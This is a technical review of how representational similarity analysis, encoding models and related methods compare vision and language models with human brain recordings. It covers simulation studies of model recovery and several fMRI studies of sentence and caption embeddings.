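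With regression, the best models matched or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every region, so the measure could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. RSA left more room for higher scores. One version of V-JEPA 2, the family of video models that scored highest overall, reached between 30% and 86% of the brain-to-brain RSA score, depending on the region. But the best model was often statistically tied with several very different ones, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and a model trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

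To break the ties, Höfling and colleagues looked at each model's scores across all the regions. They compared a region in one person's brain with every region in another's to get a list of 19 scores, called an alignment pattern. A model layer that resembles the region should produce a similar list, and the correlation between the two lists measures how similar they are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person's V1, an early visual area, scores 0.9 with another person's V1, 0.5 with V4 and 0.1 with MT, which are later visual areas. One model layer scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with the same three regions, and another scores 0.5, 0.45 and 0.55. Both layers match V1 equally well, but the correlation with V1's own pattern of scores is 1 for the first layer and −0.5 for the second. The second layer resembles all three regions about equally, so it may be useful for predicting V1 without being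 a good model of it. The correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so Höfling and colleagues required a model to do well on both the original score and the correlation.

The patterns were very consistent across people. As an independent check, the researchers compared them with a map of the brain's physical wiring, averaged over 1,065 other people, and found similarity above chance in 6 of the 19 regions. When measured with RSA, every model was less similar to the brains than the brains were to one another. Requiring a good pattern as well as a good score sharply reduced the number of candidate models in most regions and ruled out the V-JEPA models in most of them.

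This is a harder test, but part of the shortfall may come from fMRI rather than computation. Two brains scanned in the same way share the blurring that fMRI introduces, while a model's activations don't have it. The study also concerns vision, so it can't show how language models would do. Even a matching pattern would only be a correlation, and Höfling and colleagues call for experiments that test causes before anyone claims that a model works as the brain does.

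### What alignment can still rule out

Feather and colleagues reply to sceptics that no science can prove a model identical to the thing it describes. Researchers can only reject models that don't fit and keep testing the rest. On this view, alignment is necessary for a good model of the brain, even if it isn't sufficient.

The networks with hidden layers X and Y compute the same function but fail a strict RSA comparison, so a low score can't rule out a shared function. It can rule out a claim that two systems represent things in the same proportions, which is part of what many neuroscientists mean by a shared computation. Comparing people's brains with one another helps to decide how much difference to allow. If they differed as much as X and Y do, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match them more closely. Where brains agree closely with each other but not with a model, the model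 differs from people in a way that people don't differ among themselves.

Real networks may also have much less freedom than the mathematics allows. If brains have to work despite unreliable synapses, Braun and colleagues' result is a reason to expect their geometries to reflect the task. Standard training methods tend to find solutions with small weights, which could have a similar effect. The digit-recognition network had a task-related geometry after ordinary training from small initial weights, and the elephants appeared only after a separate optimisation. Braun and colleagues still caution that researchers need to justify such constraints for the systems they compare.

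According to the contravariance principle, which both Feather and colleagues and Höfling and colleagues discuss, hard problems have fewer solutions than easy ones, so capable systems should become more alike. Höfling and colleagues point to recent evidence against a simple version of this principle. Vision models have continued to improve at their tasks without matching the brain better. They suggest that moderate scores may mostly reflect general regularities of natural images, which any good visual system would pick up, and that models and brains may still use those regularities in different ways.

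## Which method picks out the better model in simulations

With real brain data, nobody knows which model is correct, so an experiment can't show whether RSA or regression identifies it. In a simulation, the researcher picks one model, uses it to generate artificial brain responses or judgements with realistic noise, and scores all the candidate models on them. The method succeeds if the model that generated the data scores highest. The proportion of successes is called model-recovery accuracy.

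A method can give high scores and still be bad at this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regression gives the true model an average score of 0.60 and a false one 0.58, and that each score varies from experiment to experiment with a standard deviation of 0.05. RSA gives them 0.12 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The usual measure of separation is Cohen's d,

d = (average for the true model − average for the false model) / standard deviation,

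which is 0.4 for regression and 4 for RSA. If the scores are normally distributed and vary independently, regression picks the true model in 61% of experiments and RSA in more than 99%.

### Three simulated fMRI experiments

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte based their simulations on three real fMRI studies. In the first, people moved one of five fingers, and in the second they made 31 chord-like combinations of finger movements. For both, the simulations compared two models, one predicting the geometry from muscle activity and the other from how people's fingers move together in everyday life. In the third study, people saw 96 images, and the models were the seven layers of an image-recognition network. Each data set had 160 voxels and eight runs. The researchers generated 3,000 data sets per model and setting, and counted how often each method picked the true model over a rival, so guessing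 would be right 50% of the time.

Pattern component modelling, which calculates how probable the data are under each model's second moment, did best. The table shows its lead, in percentage points, over the best versions of the other two methods.

| Experiment | Lead over RSA | Lead over encoding models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 finger movements | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 31 chords | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 96 images | 2.9 | 0.9 |

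The best-performing method was bound to do well, because the simulated data followed its assumptions exactly, and no test can be more powerful in that case. It is more useful to know that the other methods came close. Only four of the six gaps were statistically significant, and RSA and encoding models didn't differ significantly from each other.

Encoding models needed a penalty on the weights to pick out the better model well. Without one, the researchers had to cut each model down to a few principal components (the directions in which its predictions vary most). Accuracy peaked at 2, 3 and 5 components in the three experiments and fell to chance at 4, 30 and 95, where every model could fit any pattern of responses. With a penalty, adding components helped. It was also safer to choose between models by the correlation between predicted and measured responses than by the variance explained,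 which depends heavily on setting λ, the strength of the penalty, correctly.

A method can identify the right model even when its predictions are poor. The unpenalised models always had negative cross-validated variance explained, meaning that they predicted new data worse than a row of zeros would, but with few enough components they still identified the right model more often than chance.

RSA had to account for correlated errors between distances that share an item, and for the greater noise in large distances. Likelihood-based RSA includes both in a probability distribution for the whole RDM. In the second and third experiments, it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the next-best version of RSA. Rank correlation was clearly the worst method in the first experiment, where the two models ranked the distances similarly. It did relatively well in the other two because a few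 very large predicted distances dominated the Pearson correlation.

The computation this version of RSA requires grows quickly with the number of stimuli. With 96 images there are 4,560 distances, and the table of how their errors vary together has about 21 million entries. With 300 sentences the table would have 2 billion. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte suggest keeping only the variances as a compromise, though this ignores the dependence between distances.

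All the models in these simulations were fixed, meaning that the relative importance of their features was set in advance, so only the overall strength of the signal and the noise had to be estimated. A researcher comparing a language model with a brain seldom knows the relative importance of the language model's features.

### When regression wins, and when RSA does

In *Model Selection with Regression and Representational Similarity Analysis* (earlier titled *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*), Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how the simulated responses were generated. Most of their simulations produced one number per item, such as a reaction time. For these, they used 100 to 500 items with 20, 40 or 60 features each, made half the features relevant, and repeated each condition 1,000 times.

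In the first scheme, the response is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The relevant features have a weight of 0.5 in the "larger-effect" model and 0.4 in the "smaller-effect" model, and the rest have a weight of 0. In the second scheme, the researchers compute the distances between items, arrange the items along a single line that preserves those distances as well as possible, and base the response on each item's position u. The response depends on u either linearly or through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

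Regression here means ordinary least squares, with no penalty, scored by the variance explained, adjusted for the number of features. RSA here mainly uses the correlation distance between two items' features and the absolute difference between two responses. It then compares the resulting tables of distances with both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations.

| How responses arise | With 20 features and little noise | With more noise | With more features |
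|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Regression best | Lead shrinks, and nearly vanishes with 100 items | Lead grows |
| Position on a line, linear readout | Regression best, by less | Lead shrinks, and RSA sometimes draws level | Lead grows |
| Position on a line, sigmoid readout | RSA best | Order becomes mixed in some small samples | RSA's lead grows, and regression is often near chance with 60 |

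Within RSA, Pearson's correlation did better with the two linear schemes and Spearman's usually did better with the sigmoid.

Regression does well with weighted sums because it can learn to ignore the irrelevant half of the features, while standard RSA gives every feature the same weight. A simplified calculation shows how the weights affect the scores. With 20 features, each feature has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.2 with the others in its half. The sum of the ten relevant features has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28. With weights of 0.5, the signal variance is 0.25 × 28 = 7. The noise variance is 25 at its lowest setting, so the true proportion of variance explained is 7/32, or 0.22. With weights of 0.4, it is 0.15.

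For RSA, suppose that the researcher uses squared Euclidean distances for both tables, and ignore the weak correlations between the two halves of the features. The features then vary along 20 independent directions. Two of these, one for each half, have a variance of 2.8, and the other 18 have a variance of 0.8. Only one of the directions with a variance of 2.8 affects the responses. The expected Pearson correlation between the tables is the proportion of variance explained multiplied by

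2.8 / √(2 × 2.8² + 18 × 0.8²) = 0.54.

That gives RSA scores of 0.12 and 0.08, about half the regression scores. RSA is at a disadvantage because the other 19 directions add variation to the distances that is unrelated to the responses and changes from sample to sample. The lower scores don't cause the disadvantage, since the ratio between the two models is the same for both methods.

The same calculation explains why RSA got worse in the simulations, while regression barely changed, when the researchers made the irrelevant features correlate more strongly with one another. As that correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the multiplier falls from 0.58 to 0.31, because the irrelevant features vary together and dominate the distances. The variance explained by regression stays the same. But when the response was a linear function of an item's position on the line, stronger correlations tended to help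 RSA. This is probably because the line follows whichever features dominate the distances, relevant or not, so the response depends on the same features that RSA emphasises.

The effect of the number of features is harder to interpret, because adding features also strengthened the signal. With 60 features, 30 of them relevant, the larger-effect model explains 0.67 of the variance instead of 0.22. Regression's growing lead therefore doesn't show that regression performs well with many features when the signal stays the same.

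### What the sigmoid does

Regression does poorly with the sigmoid partly because a straight line can't follow a response that levels off. Gao and colleagues attribute RSA's advantage to the sigmoid preserving order, but it preserves the order of the responses, not necessarily the order of the distances between them. For items with values of 0, 1, 3 and 6 before the readout, their formula gives responses proportional to 0, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.38. The last two items started three times as far apart as the first two and end up about a third as far apart. Spearman's correlation tolerates this distortion better than Pearson's, but is still affected when the order of the distances changes.

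The sigmoid also removes much of the difference the methods are supposed to detect. With 20 features, an item at u = 1 has a value of 5 in the larger-effect model and 4 in the smaller-effect one, but after the sigmoid the two responses differ by only about 6%. With 60 features, the values are 15 and 12, and the responses differ by less than 2%. Regression also has to estimate 60 weights from this weak signal, while RSA estimates none, which may explain part of the gap.

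In a follow-up simulation, the researchers created multivoxel data by multiplying each response by a spatial template of 121 voxels, strongest in the centre. They also added pattern component modelling to the comparison. Regression and pattern component modelling did better than RSA when the responses were linear, and rank-based RSA did better than both when they weren't. This is a limited test of how the methods would perform on brain data, because the 121 voxels mostly repeat the one number that each item started with, while real voxels can carry several kinds of information about a sentence at once.

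A more basic limitation is that the larger-effect and smaller-effect models have the same kinds of features and differ only in how strongly those features drive the responses. A "correct selection" therefore means that the data with the stronger effect got the higher score. This differs from the usual problem, in which a researcher has one set of responses and two rival sets of features. Gao and colleagues themselves advise keeping model selection separate from comparisons of signal strength.

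### A test on real words

Gao and colleagues did compare rival features on real data, using the time people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. One model consisted of nine measures of how frequent a word is, and the other of nine ratings of its emotional qualities. Earlier research had established that frequency predicts these times better. For one random sample of 100 words, the scores were:

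| Analysis | Frequency | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (adjusted variance explained) | 0.533 | 0.081 |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| RSA on principal components | 0.135 | 0.022 |
| RSA with reweighted features | 0.311 | 0.061 |

Ordinary RSA did not distinguish between the models. One likely reason is the choice of correlation distance, which first subtracts each word's average across the nine frequency measures. A common word might score about 2 on all nine and a rare word about −2, so subtracting the average removes each word's overall frequency and leaves only the small differences between the measures. Converting the measures to principal components puts most of the overall frequency into one component, so subtracting the average removes much less of it.

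RSA on principal components gave the frequency model a score of only 0.135, a quarter of its regression score. But the ratio between the two models' scores was about 6 to 1 with both methods. Across repeated samples of 50 to 500 words, regression separated the models more clearly than ordinary RSA did, particularly in the smaller samples. Using either principal components or reweighting in RSA reduced regression's advantage.

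### What fitted weights can hide

Fitting weights helped to find the stronger model in Gao and colleagues' linear simulations, but fitting many more weights can make different models hard to distinguish. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and an odd-one-out task, in which people see three photographs of objects and choose the one that fits least. They started from 4.5 million human choices.

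For each model, they fitted a matrix W that transforms the model's activations X, and took the similarities between pictures from

S = XWWᵀXᵀ.

The probability that picture a is the odd one out then depends on how similar the other two are:

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)).

A higher T makes the choices more random. The researchers set T so that the simulated choices were as inconsistent as those of people, who agree with the majority of other people 67.8% of the time. In each simulation, they generated choices from one model, fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked which one best predicted new choices about new pictures. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data.

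The right model was identified more often as the amount of data grew, but accuracy levelled off below 80%, even with millions of simulated choices. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, with some models winning too often on data that others had generated. The matrix W, which transforms a model's activations, has as many rows and columns as the model has units. A model with 768 units therefore gets about 590,000 weights, enough to change its geometry substantially. Avitan and Golan traced the errors mainly to these changes in geometry and to the number of dimensions that the transformed activations effectively used.

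Collecting more judgements of the same kind evidently won't solve this. Fitting weights can still be useful, because the transformed models predict people's choices much better than the originals do. Avitan and Golan describe this as a trade-off between predicting well and being able to tell which model is right.

Studies that compare networks with one another give similar results. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well different similarity scores separate same-family pairs of models from mixed-family pairs. It used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random same-family pair scores as more similar than a random mixed-family pair. This was 0.93 for RSA, 0.90 for both Procrustes rotation and soft matching (which pairs up individual units), and 0.81 for linear regression.

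*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found much the same ordering, but its interpretation is less critical of regression. Different families of networks may contain similar linearly readable information but arrange it differently. If so, regression correctly measures what they share, and it is a poor choice only if the researcher wants to know which family a network belongs to.

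### How close this comes to a language-model study

A typical comparison with a language model has few items, many features and unknown feature weights. None of these simulations combines all three with brain data, and none uses a language model's activations. Gao and colleagues always had more items than features. With 300 sentences and 1,000 model units, their regression would fit the sentences exactly, and the adjustment for the number of features would divide by −701. Their regression results therefore don't automatically apply to the ridge regression that language studies use.

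The experiment with 96 images is closer to story-reading studies, since its rival models were network layers and its encoding models had a penalty. But it had eight runs of independent data with equal noise, which those studies usually lack. It also trained and tested the encoding models on the same images, so it doesn't show how well they would choose between models when predicting responses to new images.

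For judgement data, Avitan and Golan's simulations are the most realistic, because they include unknown weights and human levels of inconsistency. They used millions of choices, far more than most studies of words or sentences can collect, and recovery of the correct model was lower with less data. A researcher who fits a full matrix of weights to a few thousand judgements will probably pick the wrong model often.

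Nearly all these simulations also include the true model among the candidates. In practice no language model is a correct model of the brain, and the researcher wants to know which is closest. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study by Han and colleagues that compared methods with and without the true network among the candidates. When it was included, linear CKA always ranked it first, and cross-validated regression identified most networks. When it was left out, CKA was poor at telling whether the data came from a convolutional network or a transformer, and regression was somewhat better. Those data contained no noise, so the result may not hold for brain recordings, but it suggests that the method that best recognises the true model may not be the best at finding the closest model when the true one is missing.

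Choosing items well can help when few are available. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) simulated judgements of how different faces look from one another, using a separately trained copy of each candidate network to generate the data. For all three kinds of face image, recovery was higher with faces chosen to make the models disagree than with randomly chosen ones. The same approach could work with sentences, but sentences chosen this way may be unlike ordinary language, and the model that wins on them might not win on ordinary text.

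## Language models and brain recordings: studies that used more than one method

Researchers can run RSA and a learned mapping on the same brain recordings to see whether the two support the same conclusions. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with an unusually large fMRI data set, testing whether a language model's vector for a written description of a scene matches people's brain activity when they look at the scene.

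### Captions of scenes and brain responses to them

The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Each photograph appeared for three seconds at a time, and people reported whether they had seen it before. Doerig and colleagues used only the photographs that a person had seen three times, which left 5,445 to 10,000 per person.

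Each photograph already had five captions written by other people. The researchers used MPNet, a language model that produces one vector per sentence, to convert each caption into a vector of 768 numbers, and then averaged the five vectors. MPNet never received the photographs, but its developers had tuned this version to give similar vectors to different captions of the same scene, partly using the collection that the photographs came from. A model trained only to predict words might not do as well.

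In the searchlight version of RSA, the researcher moves a small sphere through the brain, computes an RDM from the voxels inside it, and records its correlation with the model's RDM. The sphere here had a radius of six voxels. An RDM for 10,000 photographs would contain about 50 million distances, so the researchers used about 1% of them. They divided the photographs at random into groups of 100, correlated the 4,950 distances within each group with the model's, and averaged the results. The correlation was significant across the higher visual areas, along the underside and side of the back of the brain and up into the parietal lobe.

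They also fitted a ridge regression to predict each voxel's activity from the 768 numbers, and tested it on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen three times. The regression predicted activity in much the same network. In every visual region they examined, its accuracy was close to the correlation between one person's responses and the average of the other seven.

The two methods would probably agree about location, since both depend on the inner products between captions. But the encoding model could also predict responses to sentences that matched no photograph. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as "Some children playing", and five about places, and subtracted one set of predictions from the other. The difference showed areas already known to respond to faces and bodies, and others known to respond to places. A similar contrast showed areas that respond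 to food. The researchers had no fixed procedure for choosing the sentences and didn't correct the contrasts for the number of voxels tested, so these results are closer to an illustration than a strict test.

Next they reversed the regression to predict a caption's vector from the brain activity, and searched 3.1 million captions from another collection for the one with the closest vector. Many of the retrieved captions described the photograph well, and the decoder wasn't simply returning the nearest caption from its training set. The decoder could only return sentences that somebody had already written, though, so their fluency isn't evidence that the brain activity had the form of a sentence.

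To find out what produced the match, the researchers used RSA in early visual cortex and three groups of higher visual areas to compare full captions with reduced versions.

| What replaced the full caption | What it leaves out | Match with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A list of which object categories are present | What the category names mean, and everything else in the caption | Worse in all four regions |
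| MPNet's vector for the category names | Actions, settings and relations | Worse in all four regions |
| MPNet's vector for the nouns | Other parts of speech | Worse, except in early visual cortex |
| MPNet's vector for the verbs | Other parts of speech | Worse in all four regions |
| The average of separate vectors for each word | How the words affect each other's meaning | Worse in all four regions |
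| MPNet's vector for the caption with its words shuffled | Word order | About the same |

MPNet's vectors apparently match brain recordings partly because they combine the meanings of a caption's words. The last row gives little evidence about the role of grammar, because the vectors for shuffled and intact captions correlated at 0.91. MPNet can probably extract the meaning of a short caption whatever order its words are in.

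The researchers repeated the encoding and decoding analyses with category names instead of captions, and both performed worse. RSA and the learned mappings therefore gave the same results for which of two models was better, as well as for where in the brain the match occurred.

In the last part of the study, Doerig and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on about 48,000 other photographs. Half the networks learned to output MPNet's vector for each photograph's caption, and the other half learned to output the categories of the objects in it. Both sets had the same architecture, training images and random starting points. The caption-trained networks matched higher visual areas better than the category-trained networks did, as measured by RSA. They also beat 13 existing vision models in nearly every comparison, although many of those models were trained on millions of images.

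The researchers used RSA so that models with more units wouldn't gain an advantage from extra weights. But caption training might have changed the proportions of the networks' features without adding any information, and that could also raise their scores under fixed RSA.

A probe partly answers this objection. A linear probe recovered object categories about equally well from the caption-trained and category-trained networks, but it recovered caption vectors less well from the category-trained ones. The caption-trained networks therefore made more information available to a linear readout. An encoding model could test whether the extra information helps to predict individual voxels, but the result might not be clear, since Höfling and colleagues found that the best vision models scored as high as another person's brain under regression.

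People may also have silently described the photographs to themselves to remember them. That would favour a model based on captions, and neither RSA nor regression could detect it.

### Twelve models ranked by two methods

Full captions and category names differ a lot, so two methods can fairly easily give similar results for them. *Investigating Neural Fit Approaches for Sentence Embedding Model Paradigms* (Balabin, Liuzzi and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve models with much closer scores, and the two methods ranked them quite differently.

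The fMRI data came from eight people reading 96 short passages, each made up of four sentences about an object such as an apple. (Gauthier and Levy had used the same recordings sentence by sentence.) The models fell into four groups:

- BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned to fill in missing words.
- SkipThoughts, GPT-2 and an OpenAI embedding model that the researchers label GPT-3 learned to predict the next word or sentence.
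- S-RoBERTa, S-T5 and a supervised version of SimCSE had further training in comparing the meanings of sentences.
- DiffCSE, DeCLUTR and an unsupervised version of SimCSE used contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes the others apart.

For RSA, Balabin and colleagues averaged the eight people's RDMs and computed Spearman's correlation with each model's RDM. For encoding, they fitted ridge regressions and measured pairwise matching accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. In the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language, the scores were:

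| Model | RSA correlation | RSA rank | Encoding accuracy | Encoding rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipThoughts | 0.082 | 1 | 0.636 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.067 | 2 | 0.602 | 6 |
| S-RoBERTa | 0.051 | 3 | 0.581 | 9 |
| S-T5 | 0.048 | 4 | 0.637 | 1 |
| DeBERTa | 0.032 | 5 | 0.613 | 4 |
| SimCSE (unsupervised) | 0.030 | 6 | 0.579 | 10 |
| "GPT-3" | 0.003 | 7 | 0.632 | 3 |
| SimCSE (supervised) | −0.007 | 8 | 0.567 | 11 |
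| DeCLUTR | −0.008 | 9 | 0.593 | 8 |
| BERT | −0.019 | 10 | 0.598 | 7 |
| DiffCSE | −0.025 | 11 | 0.554 | 12 |
| RoBERTa | −0.029 | 12 | 0.610 | 5 |

Only the first six RSA correlations are significantly above zero. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of the models is 0.43. It is 0.37 in the visual network and about 0.2 in both the default mode network, which is less active during demanding tasks, and the task-positive network, which is more active during them. With twelve models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so there is no clear evidence in any of the four networks that the methods rank the models alike.

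The disagreement is clearest for the OpenAI model, which ranked first by encoding and last by RSA in the default mode and task-positive networks. Balabin and colleagues suspect that its encoding score depends more on the length of its vectors than on how it arranges the passages. Longer vectors give the regression more numbers to work with, and across the twelve models they went with higher encoding accuracy. The model may instead contain the right information in the wrong proportions. Reducing all the vectors to the same length before fitting the regression would help to decide between these explanations.

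On average, the models trained to predict the next word or sentence did best in the language and visual networks by both encoding and RSA. SkipThoughts, a model from 2015, was at or near the top in both networks. The worst group in these networks was the contrastive models by encoding, but the models trained to fill in missing words by RSA.

Balabin and colleagues also varied the text they gave the models while leaving the brain data unchanged. Removing the first and last sentences of every passage changed each model's encoding accuracy by no more than 0.04. Replacing those sentences with random ones from other passages lowered accuracy for every model, by as much as 0.09. Since each passage describes a single object, the encoding scores may largely reflect what the passage is about, which is probably clear from any two of its sentences.

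### A decoder, standard RSA and encoding-based RSA

*Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* (Alcalá-López, Mei and colleagues, 2024) used decoding and two versions of RSA on data from 30 people. In the scanner, they heard short definitions of 36 personality traits and imagined someone who fitted each one. Half the traits were emotional (such as "cheerful" or "cruel") and half weren't (such as "clever" or "lazy"). Within each half, nine traits were socially desirable and nine were undesirable.

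In a searchlight analysis, a linear classifier could decode both whether a trait was desirable and whether it was emotional from brain activity in many areas, including parts of the temporal and frontal lobes and the default mode network. Desirability was easier to decode than emotion in many areas, and emotion was not easier to decode in any area. This fits people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, where desirable and undesirable traits differed by 69 points on average, and emotional and unemotional ones by 23. The maps looked similar when the researchers tested the classifier on traits it hadn't been trained on.

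They then decoded the same distinctions from the eighth layer of a Spanish version of GPT-2. The area under the ROC curve was 0.74 for emotion and 0.62 for desirability, where 0.5 is chance. This order is the reverse of the one in the brain, a difference that a single RSA score would not have shown.

Standard RSA between GPT-2 and the brain found a match in a smaller area, mainly the upper and front parts of both temporal lobes. This doesn't contradict the decoding results, because a region can separate desirable from undesirable traits without arranging all 36 definitions as they are arranged in GPT-2. The match also included the primary auditory cortex, which suggests that some of the match might come from the sound of the definitions. The researchers had joined GPT-2's vectors for up to 21 word pieces end to end, so two definitions have similar joined vectors if they have similar words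 in the same positions, and such definitions may also sound alike.

In the temporal lobes, the standard RSA scores were below the lower bound of the noise ceiling, so GPT-2 matched a person's RDM less well than the average of the other people's RDMs did. Encoding-based RSA, which fits a regression before comparing RDMs, scored between the lower and upper bounds. The way the researchers divided the data makes this apparently large improvement hard to interpret.

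They fitted the regression to 29 people and tested it on the thirtieth, using the same 36 definitions for everyone, each with 16,128 features. With so many features, a regression with a small enough penalty can reproduce almost any average response to 36 definitions, whatever the features mean. The predicted RDM would then be close to one computed from the other 29 people's average activity, and the lower bound of the noise ceiling measures something very similar. Even arbitrary vectors could therefore have scored well. Holding out definitions as well as people would have been a better test of GPT-2, though 36 definitions may be too few for it.

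### Larger models and the Harry Potter recordings

In the earliest of these comparisons, Abnar and colleagues (2019) reported low RSA scores between the Harry Potter recordings and several language models. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), based on recordings of the same eight readers and of 19 people who had listened to other stories. They used RSA, ridge regression and Procrustes analysis to test 14 models from the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families, with 4 million to 30 billion parameters.

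Li and colleagues compared individual words, whereas Abnar and colleagues had compared passages in context. They averaged each word's model vector over all the sentences in which the word appeared. For the brain data, they took a weighted average of the scans from around when each word occurred. They used regression and Procrustes analysis to map brain patterns into the language model's space, and counted how often the correct word was among the ten nearest to the mapped pattern.

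The best models achieved this up to about 25% of the time. Guessing would succeed 0.77% of the time on the Harry Potter text, which has 1,291 different words, and 2.6% of the time on the other stories, which have only 381. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, is a stronger baseline. It reached 6.4% on Harry Potter and 5.6% on the other stories, so most of the gap between chance and 25% remains after accounting for fixed word vectors.

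Larger models scored higher on all three methods. Li and colleagues conclude that language models become more like the brain as they grow, but the size of the vectors could again explain the trend. Procrustes analysis needs the same number of dimensions on both sides, so the researchers compressed whichever side had more. The smallest BERT has only 128 dimensions, so comparing it with thousands of voxels means discarding much of the variation in the brain data, while larger models require discarding less. RSA showed the same trend without this compression, which is evidence that compression doesn't fully explain it.

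However, using more than one method doesn't reveal problems in the brain data. Words read within a few seconds of each other have overlapping scans, and the researchers split the data into training and test sets by word rather than by time. *Open reviews* (2025), discussing other studies, describes how this kind of overlap between training and test data can distort scores. The overlap is also a problem for RSA.

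It's hard to say which of these differences explains the contrast with 2019. The scores also measure different things, so a low RDM correlation and a fairly high precision at 10 could come from the same data.

### Sentences with the same words in different roles

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) asked whether language models represent who did what to whom in the way the brain does, and compared them with models that represent sentence structure explicitly as a graph. They needed RSA because some of their models didn't represent sentences as vectors.

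The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. The sentences in a set share most of their words, but some of the words change places. In one set, the cameraman, the equipment and the director exchange roles as subject, direct object and indirect object, so sentences with nearly the same words have quite different meanings. The main test used the 918 pairs of sentences within a set, out of 5,778 possible pairs. Thirty people read every sentence four times in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a stronger signal than ordinary scanners.

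The four kinds of model were:

- **Mean:** the average of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order.
- **Transformers:** the average result for several language models.
- **Graph:** a diagram of how the concepts in a sentence are related, with similarity based on how much of two diagrams matches.
- **Hybrid:** separate word vectors for roles such as agent, action and location, with a weighted average of the similarities for each role. GPT-4 assigned the roles.

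The researchers rescaled every unit in the language models to the same variance, because a few units otherwise tend to dominate the similarities. Balabin and colleagues do not describe such a step, which may be one reason BERT and RoBERTa did so badly in their RSA.

Over all the pairs, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network, and the differences between models were small. The graph model was slightly ahead. Most of these pairs have few words in common, so even a model that ignores structure can tell them apart. Within the sets the results were very different:

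| Model | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The ratings came from 486 other people, who judged how similar pairs of sentences were. All the correlations control for differences in sentence length. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that the hybrid model would do better than the transformers, and that the transformers would do better than the mean model. Both predictions held for the brain data and the ratings. The researchers conclude that language models aren't sensitive enough to sentence structure to match the brain.

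Language models matched the ratings nearly as well as the hybrid model did and better than the graph, but their correlation with the brain recordings was slightly negative. Part of this gap may come from sentence length rather than meaning, since two long sentences tended to produce very similar brain activity, whatever they were about. Fodor and colleagues found similar results after controlling for this effect, but couldn't explain it.

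The results also depend on the layer. In Llama 3, a language model from 2024, correlations were strongly negative for the first two layers, slightly positive and close to the hybrid model's for the next two, and negative again for later layers. A study that reported only the best layer would have reached a more favourable conclusion. Arana and colleagues (2024) found in a review that the order of processing in language models broadly matches the brain's but varies surprisingly from study to study.

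*eLife* published *When word order matters*, and the journal's editors judged the finding valuable and the evidence solid. They also noted that the sentences were highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough. A reviewer objected that RSA doesn't show what a model encodes, and that a model could correlate with the brain for reasons unrelated to syntax.

The objection also applies to the negative result. Fodor and colleagues accept that individual features of a language model probably represent sentence structure, as probing studies suggest. If so, structure has little influence on the model's overall similarities because other features outweigh it. An encoding model could give the structural features more weight, and might then predict the differences between sentences whose words have changed places. Fitting an encoding model to these recordings would show whether language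 models lack what the brain represents about structure or just give it too little weight.

Other evidence about syntax is mixed. *Language Models That Accurately Represent Syntactic Structure* (Fresen, Choenni and Heilbron, 2024) reports that models that represent syntax accurately are more similar to brain activity. But in Gauthier and Levy's study, decoding improved while BERT was losing syntactic information. The first study measured representational similarity and the second used a decoder, but they also used different models, so we can't tell whether the choice of method caused the difference in results.

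### Why the scores aren't on one scale

These studies measured such different things that we can't compare their results to see which model comes closest to the brain.

| Study | Items | RSA score | Score for the learned mapping | Adjusted for noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doerig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 photographs per person | Pearson, averaged over people | Correlation in each voxel | RSA scores for regions only |
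| Balabin and colleagues | 96 passages | Spearman, with people's RDMs averaged first | Pairwise accuracy | No |
| Alcalá-López and colleagues | 36 spoken definitions | Spearman, averaged over people | Area under the ROC curve | No, but compared with a ceiling |
| Li and colleagues | 1,291 and 381 words | Spearman, averaged over people | Precision at k | No |
| Fodor and colleagues | 108 sentences | Spearman, controlling for length | None | No |

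The order of averaging can have a large effect on the scores. When Fodor and colleagues averaged people's similarity tables before computing the correlation, instead of averaging the correlations afterwards, the hybrid model's score rose from 0.070 to 0.122 and the mean model's fell from −0.204 to −0.378. Averaging the tables first removes much of the noise. Balabin and colleagues also averaged first, so their best score in the language network, 0.082, would probably have been lower if they had scored each person separately.

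Dividing each score by its noise ceiling should make scores from different studies easier to compare. In an invented example, one study reports a correlation of 0.06 with a ceiling of 0.10, and another reports 0.12 with a ceiling of 0.40. The first model reaches 60% of its ceiling and the second only 30%, so ranking them by raw score would put them in the wrong order.

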